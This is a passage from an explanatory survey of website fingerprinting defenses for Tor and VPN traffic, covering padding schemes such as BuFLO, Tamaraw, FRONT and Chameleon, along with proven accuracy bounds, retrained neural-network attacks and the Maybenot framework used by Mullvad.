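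Padding every packet to the maximum size cut the accuracy of a classifier that relied on packet lengths from 98.9 to 4.7 percent, but the accuracy of Panchenko's 2011 attack, which also uses packet order and total volume, fell only from 97.2 to 89.8 percent. A classifier that used only the total bytes in each direction still identified 41 percent of the pages under the most effective of the nine defenses.

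The test was a closed world without caching or overlapping page loads, which favored the attacker. But Dyer and colleagues concluded that a defense has to hide a page's total volume, total time and bursts of traffic, and that this will always add a lot of overhead.

### BuFLO: a fixed rate for a minimum time

BuFLO (Buffered Fixed-Length Obfuscator) is a deliberately wasteful defense that researchers simulated to find out whether anything would work. It sends packets of a fixed size at a fixed interval in both directions, and sends a dummy packet when no real data is waiting. It continues for a set minimum time, or until the page has loaded if that takes longer. The order, size and spacing of the packets reveal nothing about the page.

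The table gives the accuracy of Panchenko's attack on 128 pages for four of the eight settings they tried.

| Packet size | Interval | Minimum time | Bandwidth overhead | Added delay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bytes | 40 ms | None | 93.5% | 6.0 s | 27.3% |
| 1,500 bytes | 20 ms | None | 201.3% | 1.2 s | 24.1% |
| 1,500 bytes | 40 ms | 10 s | 197.5% | 3.6 s | 9.4% |
| 1,500 bytes | 20 ms | 10 s | 418.8% | 1.2 s | 5.1% |

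The second and third settings use almost the same bandwidth, but the one with a minimum time protects much better because short page loads all end at the same moment. Longer loads still leak their length. At 1,500 bytes every 20 milliseconds, BuFLO can deliver 750 kilobytes within the ten-second minimum. A larger page takes longer, and BuFLO stops as soon as it is done, which reveals the page's size almost exactly. A slow rate can even help the attacker by increasing the differences in load time between pages. With the weakest setting, the accuracy of a classifier that used only the total time rose from 9.9 to 27.3 percent.

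These figures are for an ideal case, with perfectly regular packets and a program that can detect when a page has finished loading. Dyer and colleagues admit that exact intervals are at the very least difficult to achieve in practice.

### CS-BuFLO: adapting to the connection

BuFLO also ignores network conditions. It wastes bandwidth on slow sites, delays fast ones and keeps sending at full speed when the network is congested. *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson, 2014) presents a working version of a more flexible design, Congestion-Sensitive BuFLO (CS-BuFLO). CS-BuFLO matches its sending rate to the speed of the website and sends fewer dummy packets when the network is congested.

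CS-BuFLO adapts its sending rate only coarsely, because a website's speed can help an observer identify it. It changes the rate only when the amount of data sent passes a power of two, bases the new rate on the median recent speed, and rounds the interval between packets to a power of two. It also varies individual intervals at random, because earlier research had shown that a busy processor slightly disturbs a regular schedule, which leaks information.

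At the end of a page load, one version of CS-BuFLO keeps sending data until the total is a power of two, so a load of 700 kilobytes is padded to 1,024 kilobytes. This at most doubles the traffic, and loads between 1 kilobyte and 16 megabytes can end at only 15 different totals. An observer can still see the total and the few changes in sending rate.

On 200 popular sites, the best attack identified 20.6 percent of page loads protected by CS-BuFLO, compared with 79.4 percent for the same attack on the SSH proxy alone. CS-BuFLO used 2.8 times the bandwidth and took 3.3 times as long. In a later simulation by Giovanni Cherubin, its median bandwidth overhead was 67 percent and its time overhead was 576 percent, so the overhead depends heavily on the implementation and the test.

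*Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015) questions whether Tor could use any defense in this family. Pages would take two to three times as long to load. CS-BuFLO and Tamaraw, a third fixed-rate defense, also have to detect when a page has finished loading, which a Tor relay can't do directly because it only passes on encrypted data.

### Tamaraw: rounding up the length

Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues (2014) described Tamaraw in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses*. It keeps BuFLO's fixed rate but drops the minimum time, and it rounds the number of packets in each direction up to a multiple of a chosen number. It also sends outgoing packets less often than incoming ones, since browsers receive far more than they send. In their main setting, it sent about 167 incoming and 50 outgoing packets a second.

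Suppose a page needs 1,500 incoming cells and normally loads in 5 seconds. A defense like Tamaraw sends 100 cells a second and adds dummy cells to bring the total up to the next multiple of 1,000. The real cells now take at least 15 seconds, and 500 dummy cells extend the transmission to 20. The bandwidth overhead is 500/1,500, or 33 percent. The trace is four times as long, although the user may have the whole page after 15 seconds.

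Every page that needs between 1,001 and 2,000 cells now produces the same 20 seconds of traffic, as long as the outgoing cells also round up to the same number. If 20 equally likely pages fall in this group, an attacker who sees the trace has a 1 in 20 chance of naming the right one. Rounding up to multiples of 5,000 would put more pages in the group, but the example page would take 50 seconds and need 3,500 dummy cells, an overhead of 233 percent.

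If a server is slow to answer, dummy cells fill the empty slots and count toward the total. A page with 1,900 real cells and 200 of these dummy cells would be padded to 3,000 cells.

### A bound compared with a measured accuracy

The 1 in 20 limit applies to every classifier, including future ones, because all 20 pages produce identical traces. A classifier that names page A whenever it sees the 20-second trace is right about page A and wrong about the other 19. Choosing at random does no better, and neither more training data nor a larger network can help.

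A measured accuracy is much weaker evidence. If a classifier recognizes 10 percent of defended page loads, the traces contain at least enough information for that, and a better classifier may find more. Khajavi and Wang list the strongest published result against each of several defenses. Attacks have reached 96.6 percent against WTF-PAD and 95.9 percent against FRONT, which both add dummy packets at partly random times and have no proven bound. The highest figure for Tamaraw is 25.3 percent.

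For a whole collection of equally likely pages, the bound has a simple form. A group containing s of the n pages receives s/n of the visits, and the attacker is right about 1/s of those. Each group therefore contributes 1/n, and

highest possible accuracy = number of groups / number of pages.

Cai and colleagues computed upper bounds on an attacker's accuracy for 800 popular sites. With a bandwidth overhead of about 130 percent, BuFLO left 553 distinguishable groups of sites, a bound of 69 percent, while Tamaraw left 18, a bound of 2.25 percent. In another setting, with an overhead of 199 percent, Tamaraw's bound was 3.4 percent. Tamaraw's time overhead, measured separately on 100 pages, was about 320 percent.

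The 3.4 percent is consistent with the later attack's 25.3 percent. It corresponds to about 27 groups, and 100 pages spread over 27 groups would have a bound of 27 percent. Any defense of this kind looks worse in a small closed world.

The proof depends on the traces being identical and on the attacker having no other reason to prefer one page. If one of the 20 pages receives half the visits, the attacker can name that page and be right half the time. Small timing irregularities could also distinguish pages that should look the same, so an implementation may fall short of the bound proved for the ideal design.

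### How cheap could a defense be?

Cai and colleagues also asked how little bandwidth a defense could use for a given level of security. They considered a very weak attacker who sees only the total size of each page load. A defense that is secure against every attacker must also stop this one, so every such defense needs at least as much bandwidth as it takes to stop this attacker.

The method with the least overhead is to sort the pages by size, divide them into consecutive groups and pad each page to the size of the largest in its group. With four pages of 100, 200, 900 and 1,000 cells, two groups of two raise the total from 2,200 cells to 2,400, an overhead of 9 percent, and limit the attacker's accuracy to 50 percent. Putting all four in one group limits it to 25 percent but raises the overhead to 82 percent. For larger collections, a program can find the best division.

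This calculation assumes a closed world of equally likely pages that each have one fixed size, and a defense that knows all of them in advance and does not compress them. On the 800 sites, Tamaraw's overhead of 199 percent was 31 times the minimum for the same security. Cai and colleagues saw this as a hopeful sign that defenses with much lower overhead might exist, whereas Dyer's group had expected strong protection to be inefficient. But the minimum includes only the overhead of hiding size, not delay, and it is of little use to a designer for pages that the defense has never seen.

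Some later designs tried to get closer to the minimum by using knowledge of the pages. *Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses against Website Fingerprinting* (2014) proposes sending a *supersequence*, which contains the packet sequences of all the pages in a group. If one page's packets go out, in, in and another's go out, in, out, both fit into the sequence out, in, in, out, with a dummy packet in the unused slot. Khajavi and Wang object that such defenses protect only pages in a prepared collection, while people browse far more widely.

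Adaptive Tamaraw starts each page load at a conservative general rate. Once a classifier recognizes which prepared group of pages the traffic resembles, the defense switches to a rate with less overhead for that group. The switch reveals the group, but the group contains several pages, so the attacker's accuracy is still bounded. In the most private settings, the bound was below 30 percent. In the settings with the least overhead, the combined bandwidth and time overhead was up to 99 percentage points lower than Tamaraw's. A user can't have both results at once because they come from different settings.

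### Estimating the best possible classifier

Counting groups works only for defenses that turn many page loads into exactly the same trace. Most defenses are randomized and rarely produce two identical traces. For these, Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, estimated the *Bayes error*, the error rate of an ideal classifier given the exact probability of each page producing each trace. Even this classifier, using only loading time, will sometimes confuse two pages that often take the same time to load.

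Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a very simple classifier can set a limit on the Bayes error. The nearest-neighbor classifier gives each new trace the label of the most similar training trace. With L pages and unlimited training data, a theorem from 1967 implies that

Bayes error ≥ (L − 1)/L × (1 − √(1 − L/(L − 1) × nearest-neighbor error)).

If the nearest-neighbor classifier is wrong about 90 percent of the time on 100 pages, any other classifier that uses the same features must be wrong at least about 69 percent of the time.

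Cherubin applied this to 100 pages with 90 Tor traces each, using the features from five published attacks. The table lists the highest possible accuracies, calculated from the lowest possible errors, and the median overheads.

| Defense | Highest possible accuracy with those features | Bandwidth overhead | Time overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| WTF-PAD | 51.4% | 247% | 0% |
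| BuFLO | 43.1% | 110% | 79% |
| CS-BuFLO | 38.1% | 67% | 576% |
| Tamaraw | 31.0% | 258% | 341% |

The limits hold for any classifier, but only with those features. They also assume that training and test traces come from the same conditions and that 90 traces per page adequately approximate unlimited data. Cherubin found that features had hardly improved since 2014 and suggested that they might be near their limit. Neural networks that learn their own features soon made that doubtful. The later result of 96.6 percent against WTF-PAD is far above the 51.4 percent in the table, although the traces and settings may also have differed. *DeepSE-WF* (2022) instead estimates the Bayes error from features that neural networks have learned. This makes the estimate more current, but a future network could still learn better features.

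Cherubin also criticized the method of counting identical traces. On his data, it put the highest possible accuracy of an attack on Tamaraw at 9 percent, but an existing attack reached 13.4 percent. He suspected that noise in the data caused the discrepancy. The method had considered only the number of packets in each direction. When he included everything an observer can see, the limit rose to 89 percent, because tiny differences made most traces unique. The reasoning behind the bound still holds, but the reliability of the number depends on how one decides which traces count as identical.

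### One target page and repeated visits

All these bounds are averages over many pages, but an attacker may care about only one. Suppose he wants to know whether a user opened the 1,500-cell page from the earlier example, and 10 percent of all other pages fall in its group. If he flags every trace from that group, he catches every visit to the page and raises false alarms on 10 percent of the other pages. In a test where half the visits go to the target, he is right 95 percent of the time, even though he can't tell the pages within the group apart.

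Wang's 2021 paper *The One-Page Setting* argues that researchers should test all defenses this way, and reports that Tamaraw and two defenses with lower overhead failed. Cherubin's estimates support this finding. For an attacker separating one page from all others, the lowest possible error against Tamaraw averaged 12.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the least protected page, it was 2.9 percent. In real browsing, where visits to the target page are rare, a false-positive rate of 10 percent would make nearly all of the attacker's detections false.

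Repeated visits can weaken this protection, depending on how much the page varies. If all 20 pages in a group always produce the same trace, the attacker learns no more from a hundred visits than from one, and his chance of identifying the page stays at 1 in 20. Cai and colleagues make this point about Tamaraw, but they loaded each page only once when they computed the groups. In other measurements, they loaded pages 20 times, and for nearly half of the pages the standard deviation of the size was at least 11 percent of the average.

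A page near the edge of a group will therefore sometimes land in the next one. Suppose page A falls in the 2,000-cell group in 60 percent of loads and in the 3,000-cell group otherwise, while page B always falls in the lower group. If the two pages are equally likely, an attacker who sees one visit can be right 70 percent of the time. An attacker who sees five visits and knows they were all to the same page can be right 96 percent of the time, because page A has a 92 percent chance of landing in the upper group at least once.

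Visiting several pages in a row can also reveal more than visiting one. With 27 groups, one page load can produce 27 different traces, but three in a row can produce 19,683 combinations. If people usually open a site's pages in a certain order, the combination of traces may identify the site even if each page is well hidden. A guarantee for one visit therefore covers a longer session only if the defense also hides the pattern across visits.

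### The anonymity trilemma

Flow correlation poses a different problem because the observer watches both ends of a connection. *Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2017) proved that a communication network can have at most two of three properties against an observer of the whole network: strong anonymity, low bandwidth overhead and low delay. Strong anonymity means that the observer's advantage over guessing is negligible.

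Kuhn, Kitzing and Strufe (2020), in *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication*, explain the attack behind the proof. The observer controls the receiver and watches the connections of two suspects. Every message arrives within a fixed number of rounds, so if one suspect sent nothing during those rounds, the other must be the sender. Both suspects must send traffic to prevent this conclusion.

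If each user sends a real or dummy message with probability p in each round, and messages may take up to t rounds, the innocent suspect was silent throughout with probability

(1 − p)ᵗ.

For p = 0.1 and t = 10, this is 35 percent. Sending five times as much traffic reduces it to 0.1 percent, and allowing ten times the delay reduces it to 0.003 percent. Mix networks, which hold messages back and shuffle them, have delays of this kind. Tor keeps both delay and dummy traffic low and does not offer strong anonymity against such an observer. A stronger observer who also controls some of the relays can sometimes follow a message all the way through the network, so protecting against one requires even more traffic or delay.

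Kuhn and colleagues found that the result is in one way worse than Das's team had claimed, because even a much weaker form of anonymity requires the same padding and delay. But they argue that several of the proof's assumptions rarely hold in practice. It assumes that there is a single receiver, that users send at fixed average rates, and that the observer may already have narrowed the search to two suspects.

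The original proof by Das's team left out networks whose users cooperate to hide one another's messages. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) showed that these networks can do better than the first result predicted, but that cooperation is still not enough to provide all three properties. The trilemma doesn't establish the minimum padding or delay needed to stop website fingerprinting, where the attacker watches only the user's end of the connection.

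## Retrained attacks against low-cost defenses

Tamaraw and other fixed-rate defenses have a proven bound on the attacker's accuracy, but they can make a page take several times as long to load. Most designers since 2015 have accepted weaker evidence in return for lower overhead. Their defenses disguise part of the trace, and they show by experiment that existing attacks then do badly. An attacker can respond by running the defense, recording protected visits to the monitored pages and training a new classifier on them. Such a *retrained attack* needs no secret knowledge if the defense is part of public software like Tor's. Shen and colleagues point out that retraining gives the attacker the advantage of moving second, although most of the attacks they reviewed beat only particular defenses.

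### WTF-PAD and Walkie-Talkie against Deep Fingerprinting

WTF-PAD, a defense by Juarez, Imani and colleagues (2015), fills the pauses in a page load with dummy packets. After each packet, it draws a waiting time from a distribution of gaps typical of web traffic and sends a dummy if no real packet comes before that time is up. It never delays real packets. In a closed world, WTF-PAD lowered the accuracy of the best attack at the time from 91 to 20 percent, with a bandwidth overhead below 60 percent.

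Three years later, Deep Fingerprinting identified more than 90 percent of page loads protected by WTF-PAD after training on such traffic. WTF-PAD fills gaps with dummy packets but leaves the real packets in their original order, so each page's pattern of requests and replies remains, and the neural network evidently learned to recognize it among the dummies. WTF-PAD was more effective in an open world, where Sirinam and Juarez reported that recall fell from 94 to 68 percent, though precision fell only from 99 to 96 percent.

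*Walkie-Talkie* (Wang and Goldberg, 2017) changes both the order and the volume of traffic. The browser sends a group of requests and waits for all the replies before it sends any more, so the trace alternates between outgoing and incoming bursts. The defense then pads each burst so that the page matches a decoy page. Suppose the replies to one page come in bursts of 10 and 40 cells, and those to the decoy in bursts of 25 and 20. Walkie-Talkie pads both pages to 25 and 40 cells, and an observer can't tell which of the two the user opened. The bandwidth overhead is about 31 percent and the time overhead 34 percent.

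Deep Fingerprinting reached 49.7 percent accuracy against Walkie-Talkie, almost exactly what an attacker gets by recognizing the pair and guessing between its two pages. The merging therefore worked as intended, and a stronger classifier could do little better. But the defense requires the burst pattern of a suitable decoy in advance, and these patterns change as sites change. A single alternative also gives little protection to someone under suspicion. If the program picks a new decoy for every visit, the real page is the only one that fits all the traces.

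### FRONT and TrafficSliver against newer attacks

Jiajun Gong and Tao Wang designed FRONT in 2020 to obscure the beginning of a page load, which contains much of the identifying structure. For each load, FRONT sends a random number of dummy packets at random times, mostly early. It adds no delay, and its bandwidth overhead was 33 percent in the original tests. The padding differs each time the same page loads, which is meant to stop a classifier from learning what protected traffic looks like. Shen and colleagues report that Deep Fingerprinting and Var-CNN, a larger convolutional network that also uses timing, stayed below 75 percent accuracy against FRONT.

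The Robust Fingerprinting attack exceeded 90 percent accuracy against FRONT. It counts packets in time slots, and dummy packets scattered over several seconds add only a few to each slot, so busy slots still stand out. Random padding also stops protecting the user once the attacker has enough training examples. Because FRONT chooses its dummies without regard to the page, the attacker can simulate any number of protected versions of one recorded visit. *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses* (Pulls and colleagues, 2026) reports results with practically unlimited training of this kind. Laserbeak, an attention-based attack from 2024, identified 95.9 percent of page loads protected by FRONT and 96.5 percent of unprotected ones.

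TrafficSliver splits each page load across several guards, as Tor's later Conflux feature does, and adds no dummy packets. One version requires changes to Tor's relays, which have to reassemble the traffic. The other runs only on the user's computer and distributes the browser's requests over several circuits, which is easier to deploy but protects less. Deep Fingerprinting and Var-CNN stayed below 60 percent accuracy against TrafficSliver.

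DEMUX, Yuan's attack for several open tabs, did much better. Lantern's *Website fingerprinting*, a collection of research summaries, reports that with two tabs open under TrafficSliver, 94.0 percent of the sites in DEMUX's top two were really open, compared with 70.2 percent for Robust Fingerprinting and 39.9 percent for TMWF, an older multi-tab attack. Lantern still rates TrafficSliver's splitting as by far the most effective defense in that test, because it greatly reduced the accuracy of most other attacks, while WTF-PAD hardly affected them. As with Conflux, splitting does little against an internet provider.

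### RegulaTor, Surakav and Palette

The next defenses also delay real packets, so they can reshape a page load's traffic as well as add to it. RegulaTor, by James Holland and Nicholas Hopper, relies on the fact that most page loads consist of surges of incoming data that die away. It sends every surge at a standard rate that starts high and declines, holding back packets that come too early and adding dummy packets when too few are waiting. Holland and Hopper reported that Tik-Tok, the timing-based attack, reached 25.4 percent accuracy against RegulaTor. Shen and colleagues put the defense's overhead at under 80 percent for bandwidth and under 10 percent for time.

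Surakav, which Gong and colleagues published in 2022, generates sending patterns with a generative adversarial network. In this pair of neural networks, one generates examples and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, until the generated examples become realistic. For each page load, Surakav generates a pattern and sends the real data according to it. In tests on the live Tor network, it lowered the attacker's true-positive rate by 57 percent, with a 55 percent bandwidth overhead and a 16 percent time overhead.

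Palette (2024) groups websites with similar traffic and makes page loads within each group look alike. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Order Matters*, note that Palette works in real time and runs as a pluggable transport, an add-on that changes how Tor traffic looks to a network observer.

Defenses that treat each page load separately are less effective when a person browses without a break. Song and colleagues trained classifiers on traffic from people and AI agents, and also tested three defenses on segments that could begin anywhere in a session. According to Lantern, one classifier's accuracy fell from 76.0 percent to 70.6 percent with FRONT, 64.7 percent with Palette and 59.2 percent with TrafficSliver. FRONT puts most of its dummy packets at the start of a page load, which many of the segments would have missed.

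### An autoencoder attack and Chameleon

In August 2026, Yuwen Cui and colleagues presented a new defense, *Chameleon*, and evidence that several earlier ones are weaker than they had seemed. RegulaTor, Palette and Adaptive Tamaraw (the version of Tamaraw that switches to a sending rate with lower overhead for each group of pages) had all resisted attacks retrained in the ordinary way. The new attack adds an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a short summary and reconstructs a trace from it, to learn how a defense transforms each page's traces.

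According to Lantern's summary, the three defenses reduced the plain Deep Fingerprinting network's accuracy from 93.2 percent to between 2 and 35 percent on genuine Tor traffic from GTT23. With the autoencoder, the same network exceeded 90 percent accuracy against RegulaTor and 80 percent against Palette and Adaptive Tamaraw.

The last result appears to contradict Adaptive Tamaraw's proven bound, which was below 30 percent in its most private settings. Either the test used settings with a looser bound, or one of the proof's assumptions failed, for example because page loads that should have looked identical did not. The result is a reason to check how Adaptive Tamaraw performs on traffic that differs from the pages it was prepared for, but it doesn't refute the proof.

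The autoencoder works because the earlier defenses change a given page in much the same way every time. If page A always turns into pattern 7, pattern 7 identifies page A, even if it barely resembles the original. Chameleon prevents this by giving each page several possible patterns and letting pages share them. Page A might turn into pattern 7, 12 or 30, and page B into 12, 30 or 41, so an attacker who sees pattern 12 can't tell which page produced it. Both ends of the connection must follow the same pattern without announcing it, and they can usually recognize it from the directions of the first four or five packets.

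| Defense | Precision of Robust Fingerprinting with the autoencoder | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Tamaraw | 89.8% | 88.2% |
| Palette | 80.6% | 70.3% |
| Chameleon | 40.7% | 35.2% |

Cui and colleagues also let the attacker train on 20 differently randomized versions of every trace. Robust Fingerprinting then identified 31.1 percent of the page loads protected by Chameleon, and three other attacks each identified between 17 and 19 percent. Random guessing among the 100 sites would be right 1 percent of the time, so the defense still leaks a good deal of information. Repeated visits could reveal more. In the example, an attacker who sees patterns 7 and 12 on two visits to the same page knows that it was page A.

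Chameleon adds substantial overhead. On the 2018 collection of 95 sites, it added 131 percent to bandwidth and 15 percent to time, compared with 198 and 37 percent for Adaptive Tamaraw. Its results are only a few months old and come from its inventors.

### Defenses that try to fool a neural network

Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network mistake a panda for a gibbon. Several defenses apply this technique, called *adversarial perturbation*, to traffic. They calculate which few dummy packets or delays would make a classifier assign a trace to the wrong site. The overhead can be very low because these defenses change only the features the classifier relies on.

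A defense that pushes traffic across one classifier's decision boundary is weak because an attacker can retrain and move the boundary. Suppose an attacker tells three sites apart by their number of incoming cells. Site A typically has 950, site B 1,050 and site C 1,150, and the classifier's boundaries lie at 1,000 and 1,100. Adding 100 dummy cells to A and B makes the classifier mistake A for B and B for C. But if the defense also adds 100 cells to C, an attacker who retrains on protected traffic can regain his original accuracy by moving both boundaries up by 100. In website fingerprinting, the defender moves first and the attacker can build his classifier afterward, whereas someone who attacks an image classifier usually faces a finished program.

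*Mockingbird* (Rahman, Imani and colleagues, 2019) showed that straightforward perturbations fail against retrained attacks. Its defense moves each trace toward randomly chosen targets to make the changes harder to predict. This reduced a retrained attack's accuracy from 90 percent to between 42 and 58 percent, with a bandwidth overhead of 58 percent. But the defense requires the traffic to be known in advance, so it can't be used for live browsing. Blanket, another defense of this type, works on live traffic but requires full knowledge of the attacker's classifier.

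Other defenses try to make retraining difficult. Dolos, from *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021), inserts dummy packets in a pattern that depends on a secret held by the user, so an attacker cannot generate the same protected traffic. The paper reports protection of more than 94 percent. *TrapFlow* (2024) adds artificial patterns, called triggers, to traffic that an attacker is likely to train on. The attacker's classifier learns to associate the triggers with certain sites, and the defense can then use them to mislead it. This lowered the accuracy of the Robust Fingerprinting attack from 99 to 6 percent, with a bandwidth overhead of 74 percent. An attacker who found a way to filter the triggers out of the training data would not be misled by them.

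A more general approach reduces the information that a trace carries about the site, whichever classifier the attacker uses. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Cease at the Ultimate Goodness*, do this step by step, using the same measure of information that Shen and colleagues used to choose features for their attack. However, the result holds only for the features used to calculate it, as with Cherubin's error estimates.

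### Learned obfuscation inside the network

Most of these defenses need cooperating software at both ends of the protected connection. Securitas, described in *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), runs on a switch or similar device in the user's own network and works with an unmodified VPN. It splits some outgoing packets in two, and the destination server routinely reassembles them. It also adds fake packets that routers beyond the VPN server discard. Some of those routers return error messages, which help a little to disguise the incoming traffic.

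A neural network decides which packets to change. The defender doesn't know what classifier he faces, so Xie and colleagues trained the network against a stand-in, with the goal of minimizing

confidence of the stand-in in the right answer + share of extra bytes + similarity to the original trace.

The last term is meant to make the changes confuse classifiers other than the stand-in as well. On traces from 100 websites, Securitas reduced the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting from 98.8 to 3.0 percent and that of Var-CNN from 99.4 to 3.5 percent, although the network had trained only against Deep Fingerprinting. The bandwidth overhead was 3.3 percent. In tests through a commercial VPN, Securitas increased one site's loading time from 3.89 to 4.04 seconds. It was less effective on traffic from seven types of application, where three classifiers still scored 17 to 38 percent.

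These figures apparently come from classifiers trained only on unprotected traffic. In the same comparison, Xie and colleagues found that WTF-PAD cut Deep Fingerprinting's score to 19.0 percent, whereas a retrained Deep Fingerprinting scores above 90 percent against it. They argue that retraining against Securitas would be impractical because its settings are secret and an attacker would have to train against an enormous number of combinations. But the experience with FRONT suggests that the attacker doesn't need to try every combination, since a network trained on many variations can learn what they have in common.

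Securitas also changes little of the incoming traffic, which makes up most of a page load. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that Securitas can't defend against attacks based on bursts or on averages over a time window. Their main comparison did not include Robust Fingerprinting, which is close to this kind of attack.

Some researchers now retrain attackers from the start when they test defenses. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), a study of smart home and similar devices, trains a separate attacker on the traffic of each defense it compares. It then tests each defense with fresh random choices and against attackers given increasing amounts of protected traffic.

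### The results together

The table collects the main results. Overheads are for bandwidth and time, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Defense | Overhead | Attack | Accuracy | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | Under 60% / 0% | Best attack of 2015 | 20% | Closed world |
| WTF-PAD | As above | Deep Fingerprinting, retrained | Over 90% | Closed world, 95 sites |
| Walkie-Talkie | 31% / 34% | Deep Fingerprinting, retrained | 49.7% | Closed world |
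| FRONT | 33% / 0% | Deep Fingerprinting, retrained | Under 75% | Closed world |
| FRONT | As above | Laserbeak, practically unlimited training | 95.9% | Closed world |
| TrafficSliver | 0% / 0% | Deep Fingerprinting, retrained | Under 60% | One guard's share of the traffic |
| TrafficSliver | As above | DEMUX | 94.0% of top two guesses | Two open tabs |
| RegulaTor | Under 80% / under 10% | Tik-Tok | 25.4% | Closed world |
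| RegulaTor | As above | Deep Fingerprinting with autoencoder | Over 90% | GTT23 |
| Surakav | 55% / 16% | Attacks of its day | True-positive rate down 57% | Live Tor network |
| Palette | – | Deep Fingerprinting with autoencoder | Over 80% | GTT23 |
| Adaptive Tamaraw | 198% / 37% | Deep Fingerprinting with autoencoder | Over 80% | GTT23; overhead from the 2018 collection |
| Chameleon | 131% / 15% | Robust Fingerprinting, 20 versions per trace | 31.1% | GTT23; overhead from the 2018 collection |
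| Mockingbird | 58% / – | Deep Fingerprinting, retrained | 42–58% | Closed world |
| Securitas | 3.3% / small | Deep Fingerprinting, apparently not retrained | 3.0% | Closed world, 100 sites |

Results are safest to compare within a single study. WTF-PAD, for example, used 29 percent extra bandwidth in the tests by Xie and colleagues and 247 percent in Cherubin's. On the GTT23 dataset, Deep Fingerprinting identified 93.2 percent of the unprotected traces in the Chameleon study, but only 46 to 70 percent in Jansen's tests. Jansen's tests estimated what an observer at the entry would see, and they may have covered different sites.

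*Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (2026) simulated several defenses on ordinary web traffic without Tor and found that their protection varied widely between collections of pages, even though each defense was tuned separately for each collection. Against a version of Tamaraw that runs only on the user's side, the best attack had an F1 score of 0.24 on pages from Amazon and the BBC, 0.42 on Wikipedia and 0.88 on the course provider Udemy. On Udemy, the right page was among the attack's top five predictions 99 percent of the time. FRONT's overhead for incoming traffic reached 576 percent in this study, compared with 33 percent in its original tests. K-fingerprinting was the best attack against light defenses, while Robust Fingerprinting and Holmes did better against heavy ones.

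### How little computing an attack needs

Xu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on an ordinary CPU. It has 95,103 parameters, by their count about a quarter to a third as many as Deep Fingerprinting, and takes only cell directions as input. With 350 training traces for each of 95 sites, it identified 94.1 percent of unprotected page loads and 54.2 percent of those protected by FRONT.

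A random forest with hand-chosen features, modeled on k-fingerprinting, scored 92.3 percent on unprotected traffic and 38.5 percent on protected traffic. The neural network's advantage grew from about 2 percentage points to about 16. FRONT disturbs the totals that older attacks rely on but leaves much of the cell order intact. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the cells within each protected trace and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 7.6 percent.

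The network was also more accurate on FRONT when it was given more of the page load. Its accuracy was 27.6 percent with the first 1,000 cells and 54.6 percent with the first 5,000 in the same run. This fits FRONT's design, which concentrates the padding at the start.

An attack that needs little computation thus identifies about half of the visits in a closed world. Laserbeak reaches 95.9 percent with a larger network, timing information and far more training, though it was tested on different data. A government or an internet provider could easily train such an attack and would have to do so only once, while a defense adds overhead to every page its users load.

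### Which defenses still hold

Defenses that never delay a real packet have generally fared poorly against attackers. WTF-PAD and FRONT both looked strong when they were introduced, but they barely reduce the accuracy of a well-trained current attack. In *A Critical Evaluation of Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, Mathews, Holland and colleagues (2023) judged that bandwidth overheads of 48 to 98 percent may be hard to accept when attacks remain so accurate. Securitas has low overhead, but it can't yet be considered a counterexample because it hasn't been tested against a retrained attack that counts packets over time.

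Defenses that make different pages produce the same traffic have held up better. The highest published accuracy against Tamaraw is still 25.3 percent, and Deep Fingerprinting could only narrow a page protected by Walkie-Talkie down to two candidates. Chameleon also works this way, although its protection has no comparable proof. But Tamaraw roughly triples the traffic and quadruples the loading time, Chameleon more than doubles the traffic, and Walkie-Talkie needs up-to-date knowledge of other pages.

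Closed-world accuracy also understates how well some defenses work. Suppose a defense lowers an attack's recall from 92 to 60 percent and raises its false-positive rate from 0.34 to 1 percent. With 100 unmonitored visits for each monitored one, and ignoring visits that the classifier assigns to the wrong monitored page, precision falls from 73 to about 38 percent. The classifier would still recognize most monitored visits, but most of its reports would be wrong, which hampers mass surveillance more than the pursuit of a single suspect.

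Defenders also have to consider attacks that don't exist yet, because an observer can store protected traces today and run a better classifier on them years later. The observer would need training traces from the same period, since websites change, but can record those now too.

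## Defenses in use at Mullvad VPN, Tor and Nym

Most published defenses exist only in simulations and research prototypes, but three services in everyday use disguise some of their traffic patterns: the Swedish VPN Mullvad, Tor, and Nym, a newer network that delays and shuffles packets. Mullvad's defense is based on Tor's padding software, but Mullvad can apply it to all of a user's traffic, while Tor uses its version only for a narrow purpose.

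### Maybenot: small machines that add or delay packets

*Maybenot* (Pulls and Witwer, 2023) describes a software library for building defenses into encrypted protocols such as TLS, Tor or WireGuard, the VPN protocol that Mullvad uses. The library runs at both ends of the protected connection, for example on the user's device and on the VPN server.

A Maybenot defense consists of one or more *state machines* at each end of the connection. A state machine is a small program that is always in one of a few states. When an event occurs on the connection, such as a packet arriving, the machine may move to another state, and each possible move has a set probability. On entering a state, it can schedule a dummy packet or temporarily block outgoing traffic. It can choose the waiting times at random, so two loads of the same page can produce different traffic.

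One simple machine sends packets at a constant rate. In its first state, it blocks all outgoing packets except those it releases itself. It then switches to a second state, where it schedules a dummy packet at a fixed interval, for example every 10 milliseconds, and sends a real packet instead if one is waiting. Suppose the browser produces real packets at 3, 5 and 32 milliseconds. The machine sends the first at 10 milliseconds and the second at 20. Nothing is waiting at 30, so it sends a dummy, and the third real packet leaves at 40. An observer sees four evenly spaced packets. The machine has added one packet and delayed the real ones by 7, 15 and 8 milliseconds.

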